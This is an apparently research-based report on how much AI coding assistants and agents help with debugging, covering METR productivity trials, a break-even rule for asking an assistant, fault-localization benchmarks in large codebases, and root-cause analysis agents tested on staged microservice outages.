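One of his slowest AI tasks, which was close to production debugging, was to find out why a single test in the project's automatic checks sometimes took more than 70 seconds. He had estimated 30 minutes, but it took 4 hours and 7 minutes. He cautions against reading much into such cases, because the task might have taken even longer without AI, and he overestimated some tasks and underestimated others both with and without AI.

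He thinks the slowdown made sense in hindsight. Getting the agent to do everything turned repetitive work into a game, which was more fun but probably not faster, whereas on the other tasks he simply wrote the code himself. He doubts that inexperience explains the result, since he found the agent easy to learn. He writes that today he would describe all nine tasks in detail, run an agent on each at the same time, and review one agent's code while the others work. The trial couldn't measure that way of working because participants did one task at a time.

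### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues published its results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that the results are unreliable.

The trial covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks, again with chance deciding which tasks allowed AI. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. METR (2026) estimated these changes in the time per task:

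| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is large, but the ten returning developers are not the same group as the original 16, and they worked on different tasks.

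METR considers the figures unreliable mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Leaving out tasks where AI helps lowers a trial's estimate of the time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and changes nothing on the other six, so it saves 120 of 600 minutes, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks and measures a saving of 30 minutes in 420, or 7%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the tasks that entered the trial were not typical.

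METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. The argument depends on developers being right about which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial they overestimated AI's benefit across the board, which is a reason for caution, but they could still rank their tasks by how much AI would help. The second data set suggests the same. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the missing tasks probably did have larger savings, but these figures don't show how much larger.

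Other problems make the direction of the error less certain. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off developers for reasons unrelated to AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one of them finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else had trouble saying how long the agent's task had taken.

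### What METR has published since

METR has tried several other methods, none of which compares work with and without AI on real tasks. METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff to estimate how much longer the same tasks would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these as a soft upper bound, because people also use an agent for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

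METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable work they produced. The median answer was three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a good-looking dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

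METR distrusts even the lower figures. Its own employees, who know about the gap between perceived and measured speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. The researchers could check published work for two of them, and both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could easily dominate the sample.

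METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot suggests that tools are still improving quickly for this sort of work, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current models. But it didn't measure how either model compares with no AI, and unlike an outage, the task gave an immediate score for every attempt.

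### When is an assistant worth asking?

Whether the time spent on corrections pays off depends on how long the job would take by hand and how often the assistant is right. A simple rule connects them. Let

- *H* be the time the engineer needs to find the fault by hand,
- *c* the time to prompt the assistant and check its answer,
- *r* the time to recover from a wrong lead, for example to undo a change,
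- *p* the chance that the answer is right.

Without the assistant, the job takes *H*. With it, the engineer always spends *c*. If the answer is wrong, she also spends *r* and then does the work by hand, so the average time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)(*H* + *r*).

This is less than *H* when

*p* > (*c* + *r*) / (*H* + *r*).

If prompting an assistant and checking its answer takes 15 minutes, and recovering from a wrong answer takes another 10 before the engineer fixes the bug by hand, the assistant saves time on average only when it is right often enough. For a bug that takes 60 minutes by hand, it has to be right more than 36% of the time (25/70). For a bug that an expert fixes in 20 minutes, it has to be right more than 83% of the time (25/30). An assistant that is right half the time would cut the average from 60 minutes to 50 for the longer bug, but raise it from 20 to 30 for the shorter one.

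| Time by hand | Break-even if prompting and checking take 15 minutes | Break-even if they take 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 83% | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 50% | 30% |
| 60 minutes | 36% | 21% |
| 120 minutes | 19% | 12% |

The diagnosis at the online shop took 40 minutes, so an assistant with these prompting and checking times would have had to name the faulty release in at least half of cases to avoid slowing the work down. If prompting and checking take as long as the job, an assistant can't save time, however accurate it is. This is often the case when an expert is working on a familiar bug.

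The rule also helps to explain the METR trial. The tasks averaged two hours, and according to the table an assistant needs only a low success rate to save time on work that long. But the developers used it on many smaller steps, which may take a maintainer only a few minutes each. Their acceptance rate, below 44%, would be enough for an hour's work but far too low for 20 minutes' work. Even that rate overstates how useful the suggestions were, because the developers rewrote much of what they accepted.

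The rule makes several simplifying assumptions:

- An answer is either right or useless. In practice a wrong answer can rule out a suspect and shorten the search, which lowers the break-even point.
- The engineer always recognises a wrong answer. If she acts on one, recovery may take an hour instead of ten minutes, and the break-even point for the 60-minute bug rises from 36% to 63%.
- She asks once. METR's participants often tried again with a new prompt, and each attempt costs another *c*.
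- She waits while the assistant works. If she continues her own search, only the minutes of her attention count.
- A minute saved is worth as much as a minute lost. During an outage, a wrong action can also harm customers.

The calculation also assumes that accuracy doesn't depend on difficulty. A bug that takes an expert two hours to find by hand is usually harder for the model as well, and the model's success rate may fall faster than the rate needed to save time. The table may therefore overstate the value of an assistant on long searches, where a two-hour bug needs a success rate of only 19%. The engineer also doesn't know *p* in advance. The METR developers' forecasts suggest that she can tell which of two bugs suits the assistant better but will overestimate how well it will do on both.

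### Answers that are almost right

A nearly correct answer is the hardest case for the rule because it looks like a success until someone finds the flaw. Suppose an assistant at the shop correctly identifies payment's memory as the problem but proposes giving the program more of it. The errors stop and the engineer closes the incident, but a few hours later the larger memory fills up too, and she has lost more time than she would have with an obviously wrong answer.

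Developers' main complaint about AI tools is having to correct their output. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they run into AI solutions that are almost right, and 45.2% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports over 49,000 respondents and rising use of the tools. These answers show that corrections are common, but not whether they take more time than the tools save.

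The newest edition, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Its results on AI use are difficult to compare with the earlier results because the question changed. According to Our World in Data, respondents used to say whether they use AI tools in their development process, and in 2026 they ticked the kinds of tools or agents they use at work. The survey is not a random sample in any year, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it.

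Experienced developers deal with unreliable output mainly by supervising it closely. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. The survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. On average, they rated agents' suitability for their latest task at 4.7 out of 6 and their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1. They considered agents good at straightforward, well-described tasks and poor at complex ones.

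The observed developers checked the agent's work differently depending on what they knew. Nine of the 13 were working within their own expertise and reviewed every change the agent made. Some of them sent corrections back as new prompts, while others edited the code by hand because explaining the problem would have taken longer. Three people on unfamiliar tasks let the agent write the code and did not necessarily read it. They watched what the program did, questioned the agent's decisions and sometimes rejected them. One of these three was debugging a user interface and had to use a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program, to sort out faulty code the AI had written.

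In terms of the rule, experts accept a higher *c* to keep *r* low. They read everything, so fewer bad changes get through, but they have the least to gain because their *H* is small. Someone unfamiliar with the code has a large *H* and gains the most from a correct answer, but is less able to spot mistakes.

The study's survey went to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded, so it probably overstates enthusiasm. The researchers recruited most of the developers they observed through their own networks. The observations show how careful professionals limit the time they spend on corrections, but not how much time agents save, because none of the developers did the same task without one.

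## Do assistants find bugs as well in large codebases as in small ones?

Assistants usually find bugs less well in large codebases than in small ones, but the number of lines explains less of the gap than it seems to. Agents that get no hint about what is wrong fix a far smaller share of the bugs in a large codebase than in a small one. They can often find the fault among millions of lines if they have a good description of the failure. They tend to do worst when the description mentions no relevant code and the cause is far from the symptom.

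### File, function and line

Fault localization means finding the code that causes a failure. An answer can name the right file but the wrong function, or the right function but the wrong line. In the online shop's outage, the right file manages payment's stored results, the right function adds a result, and the right line adds it without discarding an old one. Knowing the file may be enough for the on-call engineer to decide which team to wake, but whoever repairs the program needs to know the lines.

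*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of model and harness on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Each agent received the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. GPT-6 Astra, the best on the study's main measure, found 86% of the faulty files, but only 60% of the faulty functions and 58% of the faulty lines. It flagged an average of 3.3 blocks of code per bug, and fewer than half of them were part of the cause, so an engineer would have to read the others and rule them out.

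An agent can also find the right code and still get the repair wrong. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs and traced many of the failures to faulty reasoning about details of the code rather than to trouble finding the right part of the repository.

### How an agent searches

Suppose the shop has a single-file, 2,000-line Python script that reads a list of orders and prints shipping labels. One night it crashes on line 1,412 with the message `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'strip'`. The script tried to trim the spaces from a missing postcode, which was stored as `None`, Python's null value.

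An agent works on this in a loop. The harness sends the model the error and a list of commands, the model picks one, and the harness runs it and sends back the output. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, describe an agent called Passerine that has just five commands: search the code, read a file, edit a file, run tests and finish. With commands like these, an agent might proceed as follows:

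1. It reads the error, which gives the line number and the function, `shipping_cost`.
2. It opens the file at line 1,412 and sees that the function received `postcode` from whatever called it.
3. It searches the text for `postcode` and gets nine matches.
4. It follows the calls backwards from `shipping_cost` to `load_customer` on line 230, which returns a null when the postcode field is blank.
5. It runs the script on an order with a blank postcode and gets the same crash. Then it changes `load_customer` to reject such orders with a clear message, and runs the script again.

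The script is perhaps 20,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads), so a current model could read all of it at once. The test takes seconds and shows whether the diagnosis was right.

Where an agent starts depends on the clues it has. Rondon and colleagues found that Passerine often began by running a test when the bug report included a command to reproduce the failure, but mostly began by searching and reading when a person had written the report. *CLEW* (2026) describes a method that suits production failures, in which the agent starts from the functions that wrote the relevant log lines and traces their callers back towards a cause. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report that agents use about half of their budget locating a fault before they edit anything.

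### The same bug with its cause in another team's program

The same faulty line could instead be in the shop's shipping service, which is also about 2,000 lines long. Shipping gets each customer's address from the accounts service, which belongs to another team. If that team renames a field in the accounts service's replies from `postcode` to `postal_code`, shipping still tries to read `postcode`, gets a null, and crashes on the same line with the same message.

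An agent that can see only shipping's code repeats the first steps and traces the null to the reply from accounts, but can't trace it any further. Shipping's tests all pass because they use a made-up reply that still contains the old field name. The easiest patch is to charge a standard rate whenever the postcode is missing. That stops the crashes, but the shop then undercharges for every parcel to a remote island.

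To find the cause, the agent has to trace the value to the accounts team, and it needs access to that team's code and release history. Searching the new accounts code for `postcode` may find nothing, because the rename removed the word. A list of Tuesday's releases would be more useful.

The shipping service is no bigger than the script, but its bug is much harder to find because the cause is in another program. In *PRAXIS*, Cui, Krishna and colleagues (2025) staged a similar failure. An outside database returned empty replies, the product recommendation service kept retrying without logging an error, and the only alert was that this service had become slow. Their agent follows a map of which services depend on which, then a map of the code inside each one. It identified the root cause in 73.9% of tests on 30 staged incidents, about 3.4 times the rate of agents without the maps.

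The break-even rule for asking an assistant gives similar thresholds for the two versions of the bug. If the script bug takes 10 minutes by hand, prompting and checking take 3, and a wrong answer adds another 2, the assistant has to be right 42% of the time (5/12) to break even. If the figures for the service bug are 90, 15 and 30 minutes, the threshold is 38% (45/120). An agent will probably exceed 42% easily on the script bug, because it can test its answer. It may well fall short of 38% on the service bug if it sees only shipping's code.

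### Why size might hurt, and why it might not

An agent has more wrong places to look in a larger codebase. The word `postcode` has nine matches in the script and might have thousands in a company's whole codebase, while Passerine's search shows at most five files at a time. Large projects also often have many files with the same name, so an agent may open the wrong `utils.py`. Everything the agent reads takes up room in the model's context, the text the model can take into account at once. Rondon and colleagues warn that long files and test logs can overflow even a context of two million tokens. Large projects also depend more on unwritten conventions. In METR's 2025 trial, the size and complexity of the code probably contributed to the slowdown.

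Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* describes agents that follow references from file to file until they run out of time. It reports that agents with only basic search and file reading begin to struggle above roughly 400,000 lines of code. Sourcegraph sells code search, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible.

However, an agent can search a codebase without reading all of it. Suppose each step of a search, such as choosing a folder or looking up a rare word, cuts the number of candidate files by a factor of 20. Three steps are then enough for 8,000 files (20³) and four for 160,000 (20⁴). If each step goes the right way 90% of the time, the agent finds the right file 73% of the time with three steps and 66% with four, so making the codebase 20 times larger lowers the success rate by only seven percentage points. The quality of the clues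 matters more, because it determines how often each step goes the right way. If each step goes the right way only 70% of the time, the agent finds the right file just 34% of the time, even in the smaller codebase.

### What experiments found

The steepest decline with codebase size comes from *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to find and fix every bug they could in 100 open-source repositories without seeing any bug reports. The researchers knew of 4,068 bugs because the projects' maintainers had later fixed them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of these.

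| Lines of code, without tests | Repositories | Bugs the best model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 44 | 13.4% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 37 | 3.3% |
| Over 500,000 | 19 | 1.2% |

Some of this decline probably comes from the test's limits of 1,000 steps and 12 hours per repository, which were the same whether a repository contained 4 known bugs or 239. An agent that fixed three bugs in every repository would score 15% in one with 20 bugs and 3% in one with 100. Consistent with this, the best model fixed 14.9% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 25 and 2.2% in those with at least 75.

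*PROBE* (2026) also suggests that agents do a limited amount of work per run. Agents that audited a whole repository found under 1% of the known bugs. They found roughly ten times as many when the researchers split the repository into small sets of files and ran a separate session on each.

An engineer who is debugging usually knows that something is wrong, and this knowledge greatly changes the results. Lieret and colleagues reran their test on 684 bugs from 20 of the repositories, giving the agents different amounts of help.

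| What the agent knew about the bugs | Bugs GPT-5.6 Sol fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Which files to change | 11.0% |
| Which lines to change | 19.2% |
| The text of the original bug reports | 75.3% |
| Reports and lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

Describing the symptom to the agent helped much more than showing it where the fault was. The agent could usually find the right lines itself if it had a report of the symptom, but when it was given only the lines, it often couldn't tell what was wrong with them. The first table is therefore better evidence about finding unknown bugs in a codebase than about debugging a known failure.

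*Taming System Complexity* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on user reports of 250 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel versions averaged 11.5 million lines and 28,808 files, compared with 438,000 lines and 3,010 files for the well-known Python projects in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bugs. Three agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named the faulty kernel file as their first guess in 37% to 42% of cases, while the best agents reached about 70% on SWE-bench.

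In the search calculation above, having ten times as many files adds less than one step, which would account for a drop of a few points. The measured drop is far larger, so the kernel is probably harder for other reasons as well. It is written in C instead of Python, its bugs often depend on particular hardware, and it records little about itself while running.

Newer models do better on it. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, on 152 of the same bugs. It ranked the right file first in 57.2% of cases and in its top ten in 71.7%. Adding a map of the code, showing which functions call each other and which files depend on which, raised the top-ten figure to 82.9% and cut the text the model had to process by 39%. The share with the right file first did not improve (52.6%). With the map, an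 engineer would be more likely to find the right file in the model's list but might still have to check several files.

Two kernel bugs from that study show when a map of function calls helps an agent find a fault. In one, the computer froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was two layers down, in the code that sends requests to other machines. The map led the agent across those layers, while the agent without a map had still not found the file after 42 actions. In the other, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. No direct call linked the faulty driver to the symptom, so the map led the agent to the wrong files, whereas a keyword search ranked the driver first.

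Finding the right files may be the easier part of fixing a bug in a large system. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes one engineer's tests of AI agents on Kubernetes, which has several million lines of code and manages programs across many machines. The agents often found the right files but failed to connect the changes between them, or wrote fixes that made sense locally but were wrong for the system as a whole.

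### Clues and distance

The bugs in the study by Jiang and colleagues all come from large systems, so it shows how much results vary when size isn't the main difference. Among reports without a crash trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash), GPT-6 Astra found 95% of the faulty blocks of code when the report named the faulty function and 66% when it named no relevant code. Reports that had no usable trace and named no relevant code made up 42 of the 120 bugs.

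Results were worse when the program crashed far from the fault. For seven bugs, the bug report named no relevant code and the crash occurred in a different component from the fault. On these, 12 of the 17 combinations found less than 40% of the faulty blocks. Seven is a small sample, but these bugs are the study's closest match to the shop's null postcode.

Misleading clues can also narrow a search too early. The report for one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that helps other programs coordinate, focused on how the servers agree with each other. Agents often searched only the folder containing the code for that process, but the fault was in a file in the folder above it.

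Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in the kernel. They scored each answer as 1 if the right file came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third and so on. The best agent averaged 0.66 when the bug report mentioned the faulty file and 0.34 when it didn't.

*DataTrace* (2026) measured the effect of distance more directly, in data pipelines, where each step turns one table into the next. Agents found the cause less reliably the more steps lay between it and the wrong figure. Larger models were more accurate overall, but distance still affected their accuracy. When the smallest model, GPT-4o mini, was wrong, 60% of its answers lay on the path between the cause and the wrong figure, which means it had searched in the right direction but stopped too soon.

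### Size, age, language and fame

Large codebases are often old and written in several languages, and a model may know the famous ones from its training. Any of these factors could produce a difference in bug-finding that looks like an effect of size.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) is the largest study of what makes bugs hard for agents. It covers 45,769 repair tasks from 1,553 repositories. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, had attempted most of the tasks several times, and Al-Haque and Johnson tried to predict which ones it would solve at least once. They scored their predictions by AUC, the chance that a solved task is ranked above an unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

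| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the task | 0.60 |
| The repository, such as its size, folders and duplicate file names | 0.84 |
| The correct fix, such as its length and how scattered it is | 0.85 |
| The repository and the fix together | 0.86 |

Large repositories with many top-level folders did predict failure. But the researchers randomly split the tasks into one set for building the prediction and another for testing it, so the same repository could appear in both. With about 29 tasks per repository, the prediction could rely on file count to identify a hard project, even if the real reason for the difficulty was poor documentation or an unusual build system. The prediction's score of 0.84 is therefore an upper limit on what size and layout explain. Most of the projects use Python, which limits the influence of language, but the study didn't measure the projects'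 age.

Other studies suggest that codebase size is only a rough proxy for difficulty. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which tested agents on several languages, suggests that less mixing of languages, modular design and good documentation also matter. The company data from He and colleagues showed larger gains from AI in newer repositories, though for writing code in general. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision. After he adjusted for codebase size, age, language and other attributes, about two-fifths of the remaining variation was between repositories. That result concerns review, not finding bugs, but it suggests that the usual measurements leave out much of what makes one project harder than another.

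Agents have an advantage on well-known codebases. Benchmarks draw on public projects, whose bugs and fixes may be in a model's training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for this by giving a model the identifier of a SWE-bench bug and fragments of its description, without access to the code, and checking whether the model can name the affected files or even the fix.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check on 66 reports that didn't name the faulty file or function. The model named 21% of the faulty functions without seeing the code, compared with 47% when it could search the repository. Some of that 21% may be good guesswork, but the model couldn't have drawn on memory for a company's private code. They also found a leak in the repositories. In 102 of 360 runs with GPT-5.4, the bug's original identifier appeared in the model's reasoning or in the output of its commands.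 After they deleted the later history from the agents' copies of the code, this happened in 4 of 360 runs.

Small benchmark programs make finding faulty code look too easy. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that four models were much worse at identifying the faulty statements in real Java projects than in short standalone programs. Adding the bug report improved the results for all four.

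### Google's and Meta's own code

Large technology companies have huge codebases that models haven't memorised. Google keeps most of its code in a single repository, from which Rondon and colleagues selected 178 bugs, 100 reported by automated checkers and 78 by people. Passerine, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, had 20 attempts at each bug.

| | Reported by checkers | Reported by people |
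|---|---|---|
| At least one patch passed the tests | 73% | 25.6% |
| At least one patch matched the engineers' own fix in effect | 43% | 17.9% |
| Right file edited, among runs that failed | 53.8% | 3.5% |

All these bugs come from the same repository, so its overall size can't explain the difference. The researchers think Passerine found the right file more often for the checkers' bugs because those reports describe the error and how to reproduce it. That can't be the only reason, because the bugs that people reported also needed more complicated fixes. Overall, only 18% of Google's bug reports contain at least two code names, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench, so a text search has fewer names to look for.

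These rates probably overstate what the agent could do on an average Google bug at the time. The researchers left out bugs without a suitable test and bugs whose fix was 150 lines or longer. They also counted a bug as solved if any of the 20 attempts succeeded, and an engineer would have to work out which one. Newer models should do better, but the gap between good and vague reports also appears with GPT-6 Astra.

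*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that solved 42.3% of 123 real test failures in 15 programming languages, taking 11.8 rounds of work on average. Meta then tried it in production, where engineers' comments were positive. Unlike most outages, a failing test gives the agent a starting point and a way to check its fix.

Meta had earlier worked on a question closer to the on-call engineer's, which is what recent change caused the problem. Its *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that ranks code changes when an investigation begins. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of that post, *Meta — Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024), simple rules first cut thousands of recent changes to a few hundred by looking at who owns the code and which code the failing systems run.

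A language model then compares the changes in groups, with a separate request for each group. The system combines the changes picked from each group and repeats the process until five remain. With 300 changes in groups of 20, for example, keeping five from each group leaves 75 after the first round, 20 after the second and 5 after the third. That takes 20 requests, and the model never compares more than 20 changes at once.

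Meta took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a tiny model by today's standards, and trained it further on the company's own documents, code and past investigations. In a replay of past investigations, using only what engineers knew at the start, the model's five suggestions included the true cause 42% of the time. The summary reports this as 42% accuracy at identifying the root cause, which overstates the result because an engineer still had to pick the right change out of five.

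If reading one change takes three minutes, reading all five on the list takes 15. The list has a 42% chance of including the cause, so reading it saves time on average only if a search by hand would take more than about 36 minutes (15/0.42). The shop's diagnosis took 40 minutes, so a list like this would have been barely worth reading there. It would save more time at a company with thousands of changes to sift through, where a search by hand takes longer. In this case a large codebase makes the assistant more useful, even if it also makes its answers less accurate.

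Meta (2026) later reported that tracing a slowdown to the pull request that caused it was an established part of its efficiency work. The bottleneck had become the time engineers needed to resolve the problems that monitoring found.

### The Stanford findings on codebase size

Yegor Denisov-Blanch of Stanford University has made the best-known claim that AI helps less as a codebase grows. His 2025 conference talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, drew on the code histories of companies with more than 100,000 engineers between them. He reported that AI raises output on average, but that the gain depends on task difficulty, project age, language popularity and codebase size.

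The evidence on codebase size is thin. According to the conference's notes on his talk, Denisov-Blanch (2025) labelled the relationship illustrative, and it should be treated as a hypothesis. He suggests limited context, distracting material, dependencies between parts and specialised business rules as possible causes. These are close to the reasons given above for expecting size to hurt, but he doesn't test them separately.

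The research is known mainly through talks and slides, such as *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which present a panel of experts as the basis for measuring output. They give readers little to check the curve for codebase size against. The research measures how much useful code teams deliver, so a team could gain little on that measure even if its engineers found bugs faster.

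## How often do AI agents find the cause of a test outage?

In recorded test outages, agents running on mid-priced models name the faulty component first in about 70% of cases, and agents on stronger models in about 85%. Results in other tests range from 21% to 100%, because researchers break different things and count different answers as correct. The agents in these tests search telemetry instead of source code. They have to work out which of several failing services caused the outage, as the online shop's engineer did in 40 minutes.

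### How researchers stage an outage

Researchers start with a demonstration application, such as a small web shop made of microservices, and a program that simulates its customers. Then they break something on purpose. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), they kill a process, overload a processor, put a wrong port number in a settings file or make disk reads fail. Because they chose the fault, they already know the cause of the outage.

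To stage the invented shop's outage, researchers would release the payment version that never discards its stored results, wait until the simulated customers got errors, and save the logs, metrics and traces. They would give an agent those files, a flagged period such as 14:00 to 14:20, an earlier healthy period and a list of the shop's services. The correct answer would be "payment", even though checkout set off the alert.

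Some researchers give the agent only the recording, so it can query the data freely but can't restart a program to see what happens. Others keep the broken application running and let the agent run commands on it, so they can also check whether the agent's repair works.

A simple way to score the answers is first-answer accuracy, the share of cases in which the first cause an agent names is a true root cause. It suits an engineer who may only have time to check one possible cause.

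### Three kinds of method on the same 90 cases

Developers of diagnostic agents have mostly tested them against a few rivals, often on data they collected themselves, so scores from different papers were hard to compare. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on one benchmark, RCAtlas. They screened 542 cases from eight public datasets and dropped 194 for reasons such as contradictory labels, a system that was already misbehaving before the fault, or telemetry with no trace of the fault. They then picked 90 of the remaining 348 cases, covering nine systems and ten classes of fault.

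The faulty component is a service in 59 cases, a pod (a running copy of a service) in 20 and a node (a machine that runs pods) in 11. The largest case has 5.6 million rows of telemetry. In a typical case, a randomly picked component would be the right one 3.5% of the time.

Three simple harnesses leave the reasoning to the model. The one-shot harness gives the model a single package of evidence, such as the metrics that changed and the log messages that became more frequent, and the model answers from that. The SQL agent lets the model write database queries over the raw telemetry. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model write and run programs.

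Five agents from earlier papers follow a procedure set by their designers, such as written steps for each kind of fault or a vote among several models playing different roles. Seven statistical methods use no language model. The best of them, NSigma, looks for the component with the metric that rose furthest above its normal range.

| Method | Type | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Simple harness | 77.2% |
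| SQL agent | Simple harness | 72.8% |
| One-shot | Simple harness | 65.3% |
| FoA | Hand-designed agent | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | Hand-designed agent | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | Hand-designed agent | 43.3% |
| NSigma | Statistical | 38.9% |
| DecompRCA | Hand-designed agent | 28.5% |
| mABC | Hand-designed agent | 15.6% |
| Six others | Statistical | 5.9% to 33.3% |

The figures for the first two types are averages over three mid-tier models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers didn't run Codex with Haiku, which makes Codex look slightly better by comparison. On the two models that both harnesses used, Codex averaged 77% and the SQL agent 74%.

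The advantage of a language model over NSigma depends on the kind of fault. When a component ran out of processor time or memory, its own metrics showed it, and NSigma found 62% of the causes, almost as many as one-shot with Luna (65%). Most of the evidence for errors, outages, wrong settings and broken network links is in logs, traces and events. NSigma found 15% of the causes of these faults, compared with 67% for the SQL agent and Codex with Luna.

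Bi and colleagues think the hand-designed agents do worse than the simple harnesses because their programs set too much of the investigation in advance. They measured the share of model calls that each program makes regardless of what the model decides, which was zero for the simple harnesses, 29% for RCA-Agent, 51% for FoA and 100% for DecompRCA. But RCA-Agent is less accurate than FoA even though it leaves its model more freedom, and nobody has tested one of these agents with its fixed steps removed.

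The test also put FoA at a disadvantage. FoA is designed to choose its procedure based on the type of fault named in the alert. The researchers withheld the type because it would reveal the answer, and with Luna, FoA used its generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. It might do better at a company whose alerts are more specific.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared general coding agents with RCA-Agent and mABC on two older datasets. Averaged over four models, the general agents named the right cause first in 36% of cases, RCA-Agent in 18% and mABC in 6%. When the researchers gave the general agents notes and tools saved from earlier diagnoses of the same system, their accuracy rose to 59%. Knowledge about a system seems to help an agent that is free to decide when to use it.

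### The service that stopped getting calls

One RCAtlas case uses a demonstration shop in which a service called cart gets stock data from another called inventory. Kubernetes gives each service a fixed address and forwards calls from there to the service's running copies. The fault left inventory's address with no copies to forward calls to.

The cart service's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and its log filled with the message "Connection refused (inventory:9090)". The inventory service produced no errors, but its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none within a minute or so. Someone looking for the service with the most errors would pick cart.

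All three simple harnesses named inventory as the cause when running on Luna. One-shot's package had 136 items of evidence, including one showing that the refusal message appeared in 43 log lines before the fault and 609 during it. The model cited that item in all three attempts.

The SQL agent started by counting failing calls by service, which led it to the cart service. It then searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections to inventory. Its next query showed that inventory's traffic had collapsed. It submitted its answer after 31 queries.

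Codex needed seven commands. It wrote a program that compared every metric before and during the fault. Cart ranked first, but the same output included the refusal message, so Codex compared the timestamps in the logs of inventory, cart and the storefront. Inventory was still serving requests at 01:59:22, and cart's calls began to fail one second later.

FoA and mABC both stopped at the cart service. FoA followed its generic procedure, which covers metrics, incoming requests and traces but not logs, so the model never saw the refusal message. In its first round, the agent declared that it had found the root cause. mABC starts from the alert and follows the chain of calls down, checking which services are receiving failing calls. At the minute it examined, cart was the only one of the four services called by the storefront that was still receiving failing calls. Inventory was further down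 the chain and received no calls, so mABC's search did not reach it.

NSigma missed inventory for a related reason. It ranks metrics by how far they rise, so a metric that falls steeply ranks near the bottom. Inventory's falling request count came 372nd out of 373.

This is a single case, and it may overstate how well the simple harnesses perform. On the 12 RCAtlas cases from the same dataset, FoA was the most accurate method, at 72% compared with 67% for Codex.

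### Stronger models, longer reasoning and cost

Bi and colleagues ran the simple harnesses on six models.

| Model | One-shot | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
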